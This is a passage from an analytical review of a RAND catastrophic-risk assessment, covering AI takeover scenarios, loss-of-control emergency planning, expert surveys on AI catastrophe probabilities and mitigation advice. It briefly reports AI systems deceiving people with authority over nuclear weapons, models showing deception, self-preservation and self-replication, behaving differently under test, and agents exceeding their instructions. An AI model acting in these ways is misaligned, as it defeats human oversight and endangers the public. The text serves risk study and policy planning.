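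The comparison with Rotterdam shows that control can be much easier to achieve than extermination, but it leaves out most of what made the surrender possible. Germany had a large army in the country and officials who could occupy and govern it afterwards. An AI system would need some equivalent, whether robots or people willing to obey it. A reader who commented on the reply said that RAND had deliberately chosen a narrow question, and that critics should describe a method RAND had missed. Critch and Tsimerman (2025) tried to map the possibilities more broadly in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, which classifies ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all people. They presented these as outcomes to avoid and hoped to win public support for prevention, so their paper answers RAND's question about what might happen without showing how likely it is.

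The Observatory also found the full study more worrying than Vermeer's article. It quoted the RAND team as treating as serious the risks that an AI system could deceive people with authority over nuclear weapons or gain unauthorized access to the weapons. The team ruled these out as extinction risks only because a single nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. Both scenarios would count as global catastrophes under the Act.

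### From a thought exercise to emergency planning

Within a year of the assessment, other RAND researchers were writing about loss of control as a practical problem. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) called the risk "increasingly plausible", pointing to signs of deception, self-preservation and self-replication in advanced models. They also found that developers and governments had not agreed on which abilities are dangerous or when an incident should be treated as an emergency. Tests before release may not show whether a model is dangerous, because it can behave differently in a test than in use.

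The change since 2024 is smaller than it looks, because the studies were about different things.

| Work | Outcome considered | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willis and colleagues, 2024 | AI takes over and people lose control of their affairs | Is there evidence that it could happen? | None that is compelling for the next 30 years; unknowable over 100 |
| Vermeer and colleagues, 2025 | Every human being dies | Could an AI system succeed if it tried? | Very hard, but not impossible |
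| Somani and colleagues, 2025 | Human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system | How should governments and developers prepare? | The risk is increasingly plausible and preparation is poor |

The definition of loss of control that Somani and colleagues used could cover an incident that lasts only an afternoon, but others use the term for something much worse. Gruetzemacher (2026) called loss of control a legitimate near-term concern and used the definition in the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which covers scenarios where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) observed that the term already appears in a California law, a bill in the US Senate and the European code of practice, although policymakers have no shared understanding of it.

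*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played the president's senior national security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision. The players had to work out what the attack meant for national security and recommend a response. Such an exercise can reveal gaps in a government's plans, but its designers choose the scenario, so it provides no evidence that the scenario is likely.

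### Recent incidents with AI agents

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points to recent real examples of AI agents acting "autonomously and maliciously, beyond human understanding", much like the rogue agents that some people fear could lead to disaster. Such behaviour does not necessarily involve intent to harm, since a badly specified goal can also lead a system to do harm.

Cases like these support one part of the takeover argument, that people can find it hard to understand and control what AI systems do. They also make it harder to call the whole subject a thought exercise.

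They are much weaker evidence that AI could take over, because an agent can exceed its instructions without seeking lasting power over people. To meet the requirements in RAND's extinction study, an agent would also need human helpers, control of weapons or chemical plants, and the ability to keep operating after society had begun to collapse.

A few dramatic cases are also poor evidence of how often AI systems exceed their authority. To estimate that, researchers would have to run the same tasks many times and count the runs in which it happens. If agents did something unauthorized in 10 of 100 independent runs, for example, the true rate under the same conditions could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 18 percent. The figure would not apply to ordinary use, where people give AI systems different tasks and access. It also would not measure how much harm the agents did, and an agent that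 exceeds its permissions in a trivial way is much less worrying than one that attacks a stranger's computers.

According to Axios, the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* concluded that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control. AI would first have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down. Isolated cases of agents acting on their own do not contradict this conclusion, because they do not show that any system has all these abilities. However, the conclusion applies only to present systems, while RAND's assessment covers three decades, during which developers will keep trying to improve several of these abilities because customers want them.

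CFR's *Artificial intelligence is facing a crisis of control* quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic as writing that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". He has inside knowledge of the most capable systems, but his company sells them, and he did not reach this view through a method that others can repeat.

Repeatable methods for assessing these risks are still scarce. Willis and colleagues (2024) complained of a lack of rigorous modelling and data, and Geist and Moon, who co-wrote the assessment, have since tried to address this. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) uses models of populations and ecosystems from ecology to derive three possible indicators of risk from AI. Such indicators might eventually show whether a growing number of interacting agents is becoming harder for people to manage, but researchers would first have to collect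 the data and check that the indicators predict real incidents.

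## Expert surveys and the probability of an AI catastrophe

RAND gave no probability of its own for an AI catastrophe, but its AI chapter reports four attempts by other researchers to collect opinions on one. The median answer was 5 percent in three of them and 2 percent in the fourth. This agreement is weaker than it looks, because participants answered different questions and Willis and colleagues attributed one of the 5 percent figures to the wrong people.

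### Surveys of machine-learning researchers

| Survey | Answers | What researchers estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Probability that the long-run effect of advanced AI on humanity will be "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction) | 5% |
| 2019 | 296 | A similar question with different wording | 2% |
| 2022 | 559 | The same question as in 2016 | 5% |

The question asked in the 2016 and 2022 surveys has no time limit, so one respondent may have considered the next 50 years and another the next 500. Extinction is only an example of an "extremely bad" outcome, so some respondents may have counted lesser disasters.

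The question may also be conditional. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), researchers who answered the 2023 version had to suppose that somebody had developed AI that outperforms people at all tasks. Someone who gives 5 percent on that condition and sees an even chance of such AI by 2050 would put the risk from it by 2050 at 2.5 percent or less.

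Willis and colleagues did not cite the 2023 survey, although it was much larger than the others and its results came out before their report. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the survey covered 2,778 researchers and that another of its questions was how likely AI was to wipe out humanity or leave people severely and permanently disempowered. The median of 1,321 answers was again 5 percent. This question includes the disempowerment that RAND called a thought exercise.

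### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

RAND's fourth figure comes from a study that Willis and colleagues neither named nor cited. They wrote that 80 participants, 32 of them with expertise in AI, estimated a 5 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2050. The details fit the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were specialists in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons, or superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts up to about two years ahead.

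A summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. These totals are probably swapped, because the summary also says that 88 superforecasters answered the question about AI. The correct number of experts would then be 80, which matches RAND's account.

The organizers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, about 800 million people today. They counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained, a threshold that also appears in RAND's report. The medians were as follows:

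| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 30 AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | 29 AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The 5 percent estimate is the median among 30 AI specialists. Most of the tournament's 80 experts worked on other subjects, and the superforecasters' median was about a seventh as high. The AI chapter does not mention the superforecasters' estimate or specify how many deaths either group's estimate referred to.

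### Who answers, and how researchers ask

Willis and colleagues described the surveys as "a window into how the AI community views AI risk" and as a reason for more research. This is fair, because the answers depended heavily on who responded and how the question was phrased.

A median also hides most of the disagreement. In the 2023 survey, the median answer to the question about extinction or disempowerment was 5 percent, while the mean was 16.2 percent. Five people who answered 0, 1, 5, 20 and 55 percent would produce the same median and mean. If the highest answer were 99 percent instead of 55, the mean would rise to 25 percent and the median would stay at 5 percent. Neither number describes a typical opinion when people disagree this much. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential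 catastrophe at 99 percent, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, who thinks it is effectively zero.

The same survey found that AI experts who knew least about the main ideas in AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may make people worried, in which case the median would rise if more researchers studied them. Or people who are already worried may be more likely to read about safety. A survey taken at a single time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

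People who care about a subject are also more likely to answer questions about it. About 17 percent of the researchers invited to the 2022 survey responded. Self-selection was extreme at a public event on AI risk at Harvard, where the organizers asked the audience a slightly modified version of the 2023 question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median answer before the event was in the 40 to 60 percent range. The problem was milder in the tournament, where about 42 percent of the experts but only 9 percent of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meeting. Many members of that movement consider AI a leading threat to humanity.

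Wording can matter even more than the choice of participants. A discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament. The median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5 percent to 1 in 15 million when the researchers asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. The two versions also gave people different examples of probabilities, which may account for some of the fall. An employee of the institute thought the format would have affected specialists less because most had already formed a view, but the tournament did not test this.

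*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that AI researchers give very different answers about the future of AI when the wording of a question changes. In the 2023 survey, they gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, they gave an even chance by 2116, although an occupation is largely a collection of tasks.

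### Specialists and superforecasters

The tournament's organizers hoped that discussion would narrow the gap between the groups. Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win money for persuading others. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported that after four months neither group had materially changed the other's views. They suggested that participants looked for evidence to support what they already believed because forecasts for 2100 would be checked too late to affect their reputations.

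In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the AI specialists' rose from 2 to 6 percent. The specialists' figure was still six times as high, so most of the disagreement must have been about what happens after AGI arrives rather than when it arrives. Sceptics emphasized how hard it would be to reach people in remote places and expected humanity to defend itself. Others replied that AI could use many different methods and might need to succeed only once.

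The organizers could not wait until 2100 to check the forecasts, so they used reciprocal scoring. Each participant also predicted the others' forecasts and earned a higher score for predicting them accurately. Those who scored higher tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among the AI specialists, the top fifth had a median estimate of 0.5 percent for a catastrophe by 2050, a tenth of the figure for all the specialists. But this top fifth was only five people, and predicting what others think is a different skill from predicting the future. Hadshar also pointed out that the superforecasters scored better partly because they were better at predicting one another's forecasts, perhaps because they belong to a small community that often discusses forecasts.

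*What did forecasters get right and wrong*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, which organized the tournament, later compared the forecasts with the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more than specialists. For example, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and specialists 8.6 percent. The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons.

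The superforecasters' errors are a reason to doubt that they based their low estimates of AI risk on a good understanding of the technology. The specialists may still be wrong about the risk, because a forecaster can underestimate what AI will be able to do and still be correct that it will not kill 800 million people. The institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and views on long-run risk, so its results so far do not show which group deserves more trust.

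### AI compared with supervolcanoes and asteroids

RAND gave yearly frequencies for supereruptions and asteroid impacts but declined to give one for AI. A probability over a longer period is easy to convert to a yearly one. If a catastrophe has a 5 percent chance of happening in the 28 years from 2022 to 2050, and the chance is the same every year, the yearly chance is 1 − (1 − 0.05)^(1/28), or about 0.18 percent.

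| Event | Basis of the figure | Chance per year | Chance over 28 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Median opinion of 30 AI specialists | 0.18% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe | Median opinion of 88 superforecasters | 0.026% | 0.73% |
| Supereruption | Geological record | 0.0067% | 0.19% |
| Impact of an asteroid about 3 km across | Geological record and astronomical observation | 0.00001% | 0.0003% |

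By the specialists' estimate, an AI catastrophe is about 27 times as likely in a given year as a supereruption and about 18,000 times as likely as the asteroid impact. By the superforecasters' estimate, it is still about four times as likely as a supereruption.

These ratios are misleading, mainly because the numbers come from different kinds of evidence. The rate for supereruptions is based on deposits from past eruptions, which another geologist could examine to correct it. The two groups' estimates for AI differ by a factor of seven, and there is no comparable record to show which is closer.

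The rows also describe different outcomes. The figures for AI are the chance that a tenth of humanity dies. RAND's figure for supervolcanoes is the chance of an eruption, whatever its death toll, and RAND was unsure how bad the global effects would be. The tournament allows a fairer comparison, because the same superforecasters judged several hazards by the same definition. They gave natural hazards such as volcanoes and asteroids a 0.015 percent chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2050. If they accepted the eruption rate in the geological record, they must have thought that at most about 1 supereruption in 12 would be that deadly.

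On this measure, the superforecasters considered AI nearly 50 times as dangerous as natural hazards but less than half as dangerous as nuclear weapons, to which they assigned a probability of 1.83 percent. These estimates all concern the same outcome, though they are all opinions.

A constant yearly chance also poorly describes what the participants believed. The specialists' medians imply a yearly chance of about 0.04 percent until 2030, 0.24 percent from then until 2050, and 0.15 percent for the rest of the century. The specialists apparently expected the danger to be greatest between 2030 and 2050, whereas the danger from a supervolcano does not vary in this way.

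### Whether planners should use the numbers

Officials have to rank risks even without good data, which is a reason to use opinions when nothing better exists. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) likewise argues that subjective estimates are important for setting priorities even though no objective probability is available. It also warns that many experts give no time frame, and that some use "doom" to mean extinction while others mean a permanent loss of control.

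However, people easily drop the caveats when they repeat numbers, as RAND's own chapter did with the specialists' 5 percent figure. A ranking based on such numbers could also change completely if the next survey worded its questions differently.

These are good reasons not to rank AI against other hazards by a single number, but weaker reasons to leave out numbers altogether. Estimates of the risk of nuclear war are also largely opinion, yet RAND included their range in its summary table. Willis and colleagues could have done the same with the survey results for AI, with a note on who was surveyed.

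A planner can sometimes make a decision without knowing which estimate is right. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes its own probabilities as rough guesses and examines how much risk of extinction a benevolent planner should accept in return for faster economic growth. The same approach works for a precaution. If an agency calculates that a safety programme is worth its cost when the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 is above 0.5 percent, it can go ahead without deciding between the two groups in the tournament, because both gave a higher figure. If the threshold were 2 percent, the agency would have to decide which group to believe.

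The tournament's organizers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent different catastrophes. Both groups gave the largest share to AI, even though the superforecasters considered nuclear weapons the greater danger. The superforecasters may have thought the money would do more good there because too few people were already working on AI. When they had to divide $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody was spending anything on prevention, they put nuclear weapons first in their final answers.

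### Surveys since the assessment

In the largest recent study of AI catastrophe, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 experts in three Delphi rounds in late 2025. They asked how likely each of 24 categories of AI risk was to cause harm at different levels of severity within five years. Assuming governments and companies continued as they were, the experts gave 18 categories at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm. Among the most severe risks, dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, ranked highest at 21.5 percent. With practical, affordable precautions, five categories stayed above 10 percent and all 24 above 5 percent.

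These figures seem far more alarming than the tournament's, but they rest on a much lower threshold for catastrophe. The median AI specialist in the tournament put the chance of catastrophe by 2030, nearly the same deadline, at 0.35 percent. Saeri and colleagues counted anything that caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of civilization. RAND's borrowed threshold was 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses, and the tournament's was about 800 million deaths. An AI-assisted cyberattack that cost companies $150 billion would therefore be a catastrophe only in the 2026 study. That study also reports means, which very high answers pull upwards, and its experts had three more years of progress in AI to consider.

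Saeri and colleagues stated clearly that their results summarize beliefs rather than real-world frequencies, and warned that small changes to the severity scale could move a category across the 10 percent line. They described the tournament less carefully, writing that its forecasters put the risk of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 percent. That figure was the AI specialists' median, so they too left out the superforecasters.

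The 24 probabilities do not add up to an overall risk because the categories overlap. If an AI system helped somebody make a biological weapon, for example, the event could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. A calculation that ignored this overlap and gave each category an independent 5 percent chance would produce a 71 percent chance of at least one catastrophe in five years, even with precautions. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the press release for the study, contains the same warning against combining the figures.

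Neil Thompson of MIT, one of the study's authors, said in the release that people would consider risks of 10 percent intolerable in nuclear power or aviation. The comparison helps show what society accepts, but as a measurement it has the same weakness as the comparison with supervolcanoes. Aviation authorities have decades of records of flights and crashes, while the AI figures are averages of what experts believe.

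Many other surveys are about what AI will be able to do. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts, whose 2025 results appear in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. The median expert thought that by 2040 AI would be comparable to a "technology of the century". The panel also estimated the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics, by then. A quarter of the experts gave this an 81 percent chance, and another quarter gave it 30 percent. Such forecasts matter for catastrophic risk because most takeover scenarios require very capable AI. But they are not estimates of the risk, and two people who expect AGI in the same year can disagree about whether it will be dangerous.

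RAND has since carried out its own Delphi study on policy. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 experts in the United States in early 2025 to judge 11 types of legal and policy measure. The summary of results reports which measures the experts thought could reduce the probability of catastrophe, but gives no figure for that probability. The experts were doubtful about most of the measures, and became more doubtful about feasibility over the course of the study. They considered incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards, the most promising, and ranked mandatory audits and mandatory standards among the least promising. They thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures in the next five to ten years.

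## How AI compared with the other five hazards and what RAND recommended

In the assessment's closing chapter, Willis and colleagues compared AI with the other five hazards and used the comparison to advise governments. The comparison was mostly qualitative because evidence is sparse for many of the hazards and the processes behind them differ so much.

### The six hazards side by side

| Hazard | Most significant consequences | Likelihood | Evidence | Next ten years |
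|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Amplifies nuclear war, pandemics and climate change; could destabilize institutions and disempower people | Deeply uncertain; depends on human decisions | Little empirical evidence and little rigorous modelling | Increasing |
| Asteroids and comets | Widespread destruction; large objects could cause human extinction | City-sized damage about every 100 years, country-sized every 100,000, global every 10 million | Geological record and astronomical observation | Constant or decreasing |
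| Nuclear war | Hundreds of millions of direct deaths, possibly billions of indirect ones | Estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80% | Good for direct effects, weaker for indirect ones | Increasing |
| Climate change | Death, disruption and damage to ecosystems; slower economic growth | Over 90% for warming above 2°C this century, under 1% for warming above 4°C | Good observations and near-term projections; tipping points very uncertain | Increasing |
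| Pandemics | Death and illness; economic and social disruption | No overall figure; human behaviour is raising it | Strong for natural outbreaks, little for accidents or engineered pathogens | Increasing |
| Supervolcanoes | Damage to ecosystems, leading to deaths and instability | About once in 15,000 years | Clear that supereruptions occur; timing and global effects uncertain | Constant |

The entry for pandemics has no number either, but the pandemic chapter gives a less than 0.02 percent annual chance of an influenza pandemic as deadly as the one in 1918. The AI chapter gives no equivalent figure for any of its scenarios.

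The evidence is poor for engineered pandemics as well as AI. Willis and colleagues used almost the same words about both, and found "little evidence" for engineered pandemics too. However, scientists know a good deal about what a pandemic does once it has started, whatever its cause. With AI, Willis and colleagues are unsure both how likely a catastrophe is and what it would look like.

The rows also overlap, since deaths from a nuclear war that AI helped to start would belong in two of them. Oddly, RAND's ten-year forecasts for the other hazards barely mention AI's amplifying effect. RAND attributes the rising risk of nuclear war to the spread of nuclear weapons and the greater potential for conflict between states that have them. Its reasons for the rising risk from climate change include growing emissions and the gap between governments' policies and their goals. It doesn't mention AI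 in either case. The closest entry is "increasing capability for bioterrorism" under pandemics, which could include help from AI.

RAND found that four factors influence all six risks: technological change, the quality of global governance, failures of human development, and interactions among the hazards. For example, a severe pandemic could increase the risk of war, and the shock of a very large asteroid impact could trigger a volcanic eruption. Willis and colleagues also thought that instability in society might increase the misuse of AI and would make it harder for countries to agree on rules.

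Some of the short entries in RAND's summary table leave out important qualifications. The table lists human extinction as a possible result of the ecological damage from a nuclear war, but according to the nuclear chapter, extinction is unlikely unless someone designs and uses nuclear weapons for that purpose. The entry for AI's ten-year trend has a similar problem.

### Whether the risk from AI is increasing

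RAND's table of changes in risk over the next decade rates AI as "Increasing", and the AI chapter's summary table also shows the risks continuing to grow as AI becomes more capable and more widely used. But the text accompanying the first table describes only pandemics, climate change and nuclear war as increasing risks, and treats AI separately. For AI, Willis and colleagues wrote, it is "difficult to determine anticipated changes in risk with any confidence". They said the table would mark each trend as constant, increasing, decreasing or uncertain, but they marked none of the six hazards as uncertain.

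Two other passages suggest that RAND expected the risk from AI to rise but did not know by how much. On the following page, the report says that the trend for the next decade suggests increased risk from AI, but that the pace and limits of the change are deeply uncertain. Its opening summary also confines the doubt to the "extent or magnitude" of the change.

This is probably the best reading, but the assessment better supports a narrower claim, that the opportunities for AI to do harm are increasing. The risk also depends on safeguards. If wider use multiplied the risk by 1.5 and better safeguards then halved it, the risk would end up a quarter lower than it started. If the safeguards cut it by only a fifth, it would end up a fifth higher. Willis and colleagues listed international agreement on rules and progress in safety technology as reasons the risk from AI might fall.

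RAND wrote that the pandemic hazard was growing, but that it was unclear how much the overall risk was increasing, because detection, treatment and vaccines were improving too. The same wording would have suited AI. Giving only a direction also doesn't answer Congress's question, which was whether risks were likely to rise or fall *significantly*.

### The chart of evidence and geographic extent

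In the closing chapter, Willis and colleagues use a chart to match hazards with ways of managing them. The horizontal axis shows how far the consequences would spread, from one region to the whole world. The vertical axis shows the quality of the evidence, with the best at the bottom. Most hazards appear more than once because different forms of the same hazard can call for different preparations, as small and large asteroids do.

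AI has two entries, which are unaligned AGI (a general AI system whose goals conflict with what people want) and AI's effects on existing risks. In the text, the team put risks from AI, extreme climate change, and intentional pandemics near the top of the chart, where the evidence is weakest. It put the risks of developing AGI on the chart's global side.

According to a note under the chart, the placement and size of the ovals are a "qualitative depiction" based on the authors' interpretation of the earlier chapters. The ovals are not based on measurements, so readers cannot conclude that the evidence on one hazard is, say, twice as good as that on another. The chart also leaves out likelihood and severity. A software fault that delayed flights everywhere for a day would be global but mild, while a local disaster can kill hundreds of thousands of people.

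The entry for AI's effects on existing risks is particularly hard to interpret because a single oval covers the different hazards AI could amplify, which vary in scale and in the quality of the evidence. An AI-assisted attack on one power company might black out a single region, while a nuclear war that began with a false warning could affect the whole world. Researchers have run controlled experiments on AI and biology, but for nuclear war they rely mostly on strategic reasoning.

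The entry for unaligned AGI fits poorly with the AI chapter, in which the same team dismissed takeover scenarios as thought exercises. In the closing chapter, Willis and colleagues wrote that how, whether and when AGI might threaten people "remain subjects of serious debate", and that threats of this kind can be described only through scenarios. They treated the evidence as weak in both chapters, but in the AI chapter this was their reason to set the takeover scenarios aside, while in the closing chapter it was their reason to plan with scenarios instead of forecasts. The second approach is more useful to an official who has to prepare for an uncertain threat.

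### Four types of mitigation

Willis and colleagues organized the possible responses using a framework adapted from the risk analyst M. Granger Morgan. Morgan separated the stages by which a danger turns into harm: people and property become exposed to it, it has physical effects, and those effects damage things people value. People can intervene at each stage. The RAND team turned this framework into four types of mitigation and illustrated them with solar storms.

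| Type of mitigation | Solar storms | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the likelihood | Avoid electricity or use other kinds of energy | Develop safe, secure and trustworthy systems; pause development until safety protocols exist |
| Disrupt the mechanisms that lead to harm | Protect electronic equipment; switch off grids automatically after a warning | Assess the risks of each use; keep human oversight in high-risk areas; monitor systems after release; keep the ability to change them or roll them back |
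| Reduce the severity of the effects | Stockpile transformers and other equipment; build small local grids | (blank) |
| Improve response and recovery | Stockpile food and supplies; fund recovery operations | "Not applicable" |

Nobody can prevent a solar storm, so reducing the likelihood here means reducing society's exposure to one, for example by giving up electricity, which Willis and colleagues acknowledged could be too costly. Each of the other types of measure is a fallback if the earlier ones fail.

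RAND recommends continued human oversight of AI decisions in high-risk areas, which assumes that AI will be used there. It does not recommend keeping AI out of certain systems altogether, such as the control of nuclear weapons. Oversight is less reliable protection than exclusion, because people tend to trust automated advice too much.

Willis and colleagues pointed to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework for guidance on safe development. The framework lists the characteristics of trustworthy AI, including reliability, security, accountability, privacy and fairness. They also mentioned proposals to control access to the specialized hardware needed to build large AI systems. One obstacle is that developers may have little reason to be careful. The team quoted the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who observed that a company can profit from a complicated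 model for predicting crime while a prisoner serves extra years because of an error in the model.

RAND listed a pause as an option without endorsing it. A pause would be meant to let safety work catch up with development, but the chapter does not specify which protocols would be enough or who would decide when they were ready. A pause would also delay benefits. In the closing chapter, Willis and colleagues warned that precautions can create risks by impeding useful activities.

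Monitoring and rollback are more modest measures. Developers or users watch how a system behaves after release and restore an earlier version if something goes wrong. The AI chapter leaves open how to monitor a system and detect a problem. Rollback also works only while people still control the system and before the harm becomes irreversible, so it would not help after a missile launch.

The closing chapter contains another inconsistency about these measures. Willis and colleagues write that technical and logistical options exist for every hazard except the catastrophic and existential risk from AI, but the AI chapter refers to "countless technical mitigations", including ordinary cybersecurity and new methods of training, testing and verification. They may have meant that nobody has shown these techniques would prevent a catastrophe, but that standard would also exclude several of their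 options for asteroids, which are still experimental.

Most of what RAND listed for AI was advice that developers and governments can still follow in late 2026, but the 2023 executive order is no longer in force. It had required AI developers to share safety test results with the government and directed DHS and other departments to assess AI's risks to critical sectors. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, less than three months after RAND published the assessment. NIST's framework did not depend on the order, because it is voluntary and older. The European Union's AI Act, which RAND described as proposed, became law in 2024, but its requirements for human oversight and monitoring of high-risk systems have yet to take effect. The Bletchley Declaration was never binding, and the US government has not adopted a general pause.

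### Why RAND left out severity and recovery

The table in the AI chapter has no separate entry for reducing the severity of an AI catastrophe, and Willis and colleagues do not explain why. The reason may partly be classification, since switching off a faulty system early would also limit the damage it does. The omission is still striking because the team was willing to list speculative measures for supervolcanoes, whose physical effects it understood. These included untested ideas such as containing ash with "stratospheric tents".

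The report did explain the entry for recovery. Willis and colleagues argued that AI could lead to catastrophe in so many undefined ways that reviewing how society might recover from all of them would be impractical or even infeasible. This makes sense for a takeover by AGI, because nobody knows what such a system would do or whether people would still be able to organize a recovery.

The argument is much weaker for AI as an amplifier, which is how the report mainly describes AI. Survivors of a nuclear war will need the same things whether or not AI contributed to it. RAND's entry for nuclear war lists stockpiles of food and medical supplies and arrangements to keep government running. If AI helps someone start a pandemic, doctors will need vaccines and treatments quickly, as they would in a natural one. The team could have referred readers to the recovery measures for those hazards.

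Weak evidence about a hazard's causes need not prevent planning for it. In RAND's assessment, Willis and colleagues found little evidence for judging how likely an engineered pandemic is, but they still recommended faster development of medical countermeasures and better public communication.

### The five recommendations

Willis and colleagues addressed their recommendations to the United States and other countries:

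1. **Use comprehensive risk assessments.** Governments should consider damage to ecosystems, society and human capabilities as well as deaths. They should manage the risks with a portfolio of measures, some to make catastrophes less likely and others to limit the consequences.
2. **Fund more research.** The federal government should coordinate and expand research on the causes of these risks and on ways to reduce them. The first step is to bring different disciplines, sectors and countries together to decide what to study.
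3. **Develop plans when the evidence is adequate.** For well-understood hazards with limited effects, such as small asteroids, countries should use and test their existing emergency plans. For well-understood hazards with global effects, such as large eruptions, they should plan together.
4. **Expand international cooperation.** Countries should monitor global threats and share what they find, through existing organizations where possible. The team named the development of AGI among the risks that need this.
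5. **Adapt planning to uncertainty that research cannot remove.** Planners should imagine many plausible futures and test their strategies against all of them, using tools such as scenarios and games. The team named AI, extreme climate change and intentional pandemics as the main candidates.

None of these recommendations is about AI alone. The team did not advise Congress to regulate AI developers, nor did it ask any agency to take charge of the risk. It presented safe development, a pause and human oversight only as options.

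The advice on research is the easiest to apply to AI, because researchers can investigate much of the uncertainty. But Willis and colleagues expected some uncertainty to remain despite further research, so the government would eventually have to make decisions without resolving it.

### Planning before the evidence is adequate

RAND's advice to develop plans when the evidence is adequate seems to exclude AI. RAND found little evidence on the likelihood or consequences of an AI catastrophe, and did not say how much would be enough. An agency that followed this recommendation alone could put off planning for AI indefinitely, perhaps until a disaster provided the evidence and it was too late to prepare.

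One objection is that people need food, power and communications after any disaster, and governments can protect these without knowing which disaster will come. A spare transformer is equally useful after a solar storm, a conventional cyberattack or an attack by an AI system. Congress similarly required a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs whatever the cause of the emergency.

RAND's closing chapter is hard to reconcile with the claim that recovery is not applicable to AI. Willis and colleagues wrote that work on society's resilience, government capacity and civil defence would help with "many—possibly all" of the catastrophic risks they studied. They preferred such measures because these cost less overall and offer some protection against unforeseen dangers.

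The objection also exposes a weakness in the chart, which combines evidence about probability, causes and consequences on one axis. Planners need to know what might cause a disaster to prevent it, and they need some idea of its probability to decide how much to spend. To organize relief, they mainly need to know what people will lack and for how long. The evidence on a long blackout that AI might help cause, for example, is poor on causes and probability but good enough on consequences to organize relief.

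General preparations have limits, however. Stored food would do little for people who had lost control of their institutions to AI. Unlike an asteroid, an AI system that was still running might also attack a repaired grid again or interfere with emergency communications. Responders would then need equipment that works without the affected networks, a way to isolate the system, and clear authority to shut it down. Preparing these requires some knowledge of the pathway.

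The recommendation on irresolvable uncertainty offers a way to plan for such cases. It explicitly mentions AI, so Willis and colleagues cannot have meant that governments should wait for better evidence before doing any planning for AI. The two recommendations are compatible if they call for different kinds of plan. A conventional plan assigns tasks for an event whose main features are known. Under deep uncertainty, RAND advised looking for strategies that work reasonably well across many scenarios, even if none is the best response to any single scenario.

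Suppose a power company can afford either spare transformers or software that recognizes attacks by AI systems. The software might be the better purchase if planners knew such an attack was coming. Otherwise, the transformers are the safer choice because they are useful in several scenarios. In other cases, a measure specific to AI could be better, especially if it were cheap and prevented irreparable damage.

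RAND also advised designing strategies that change as new information arrives. For AI, officials could decide in advance what would make them act. For example, they could agree to tighten controls on synthetic DNA orders if a laboratory trial showed that AI had substantially increased beginners' success. They would not have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe first, and they would still have a plan if the result was disappointing or ambiguous.

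The weakness of this approach is that officials can run a game, identify a gap and then do nothing about it, whereas a formal plan gives named agencies tasks that others can check. Willis and colleagues did not say who should run the exercises for AI, how often, or who should act on the results.

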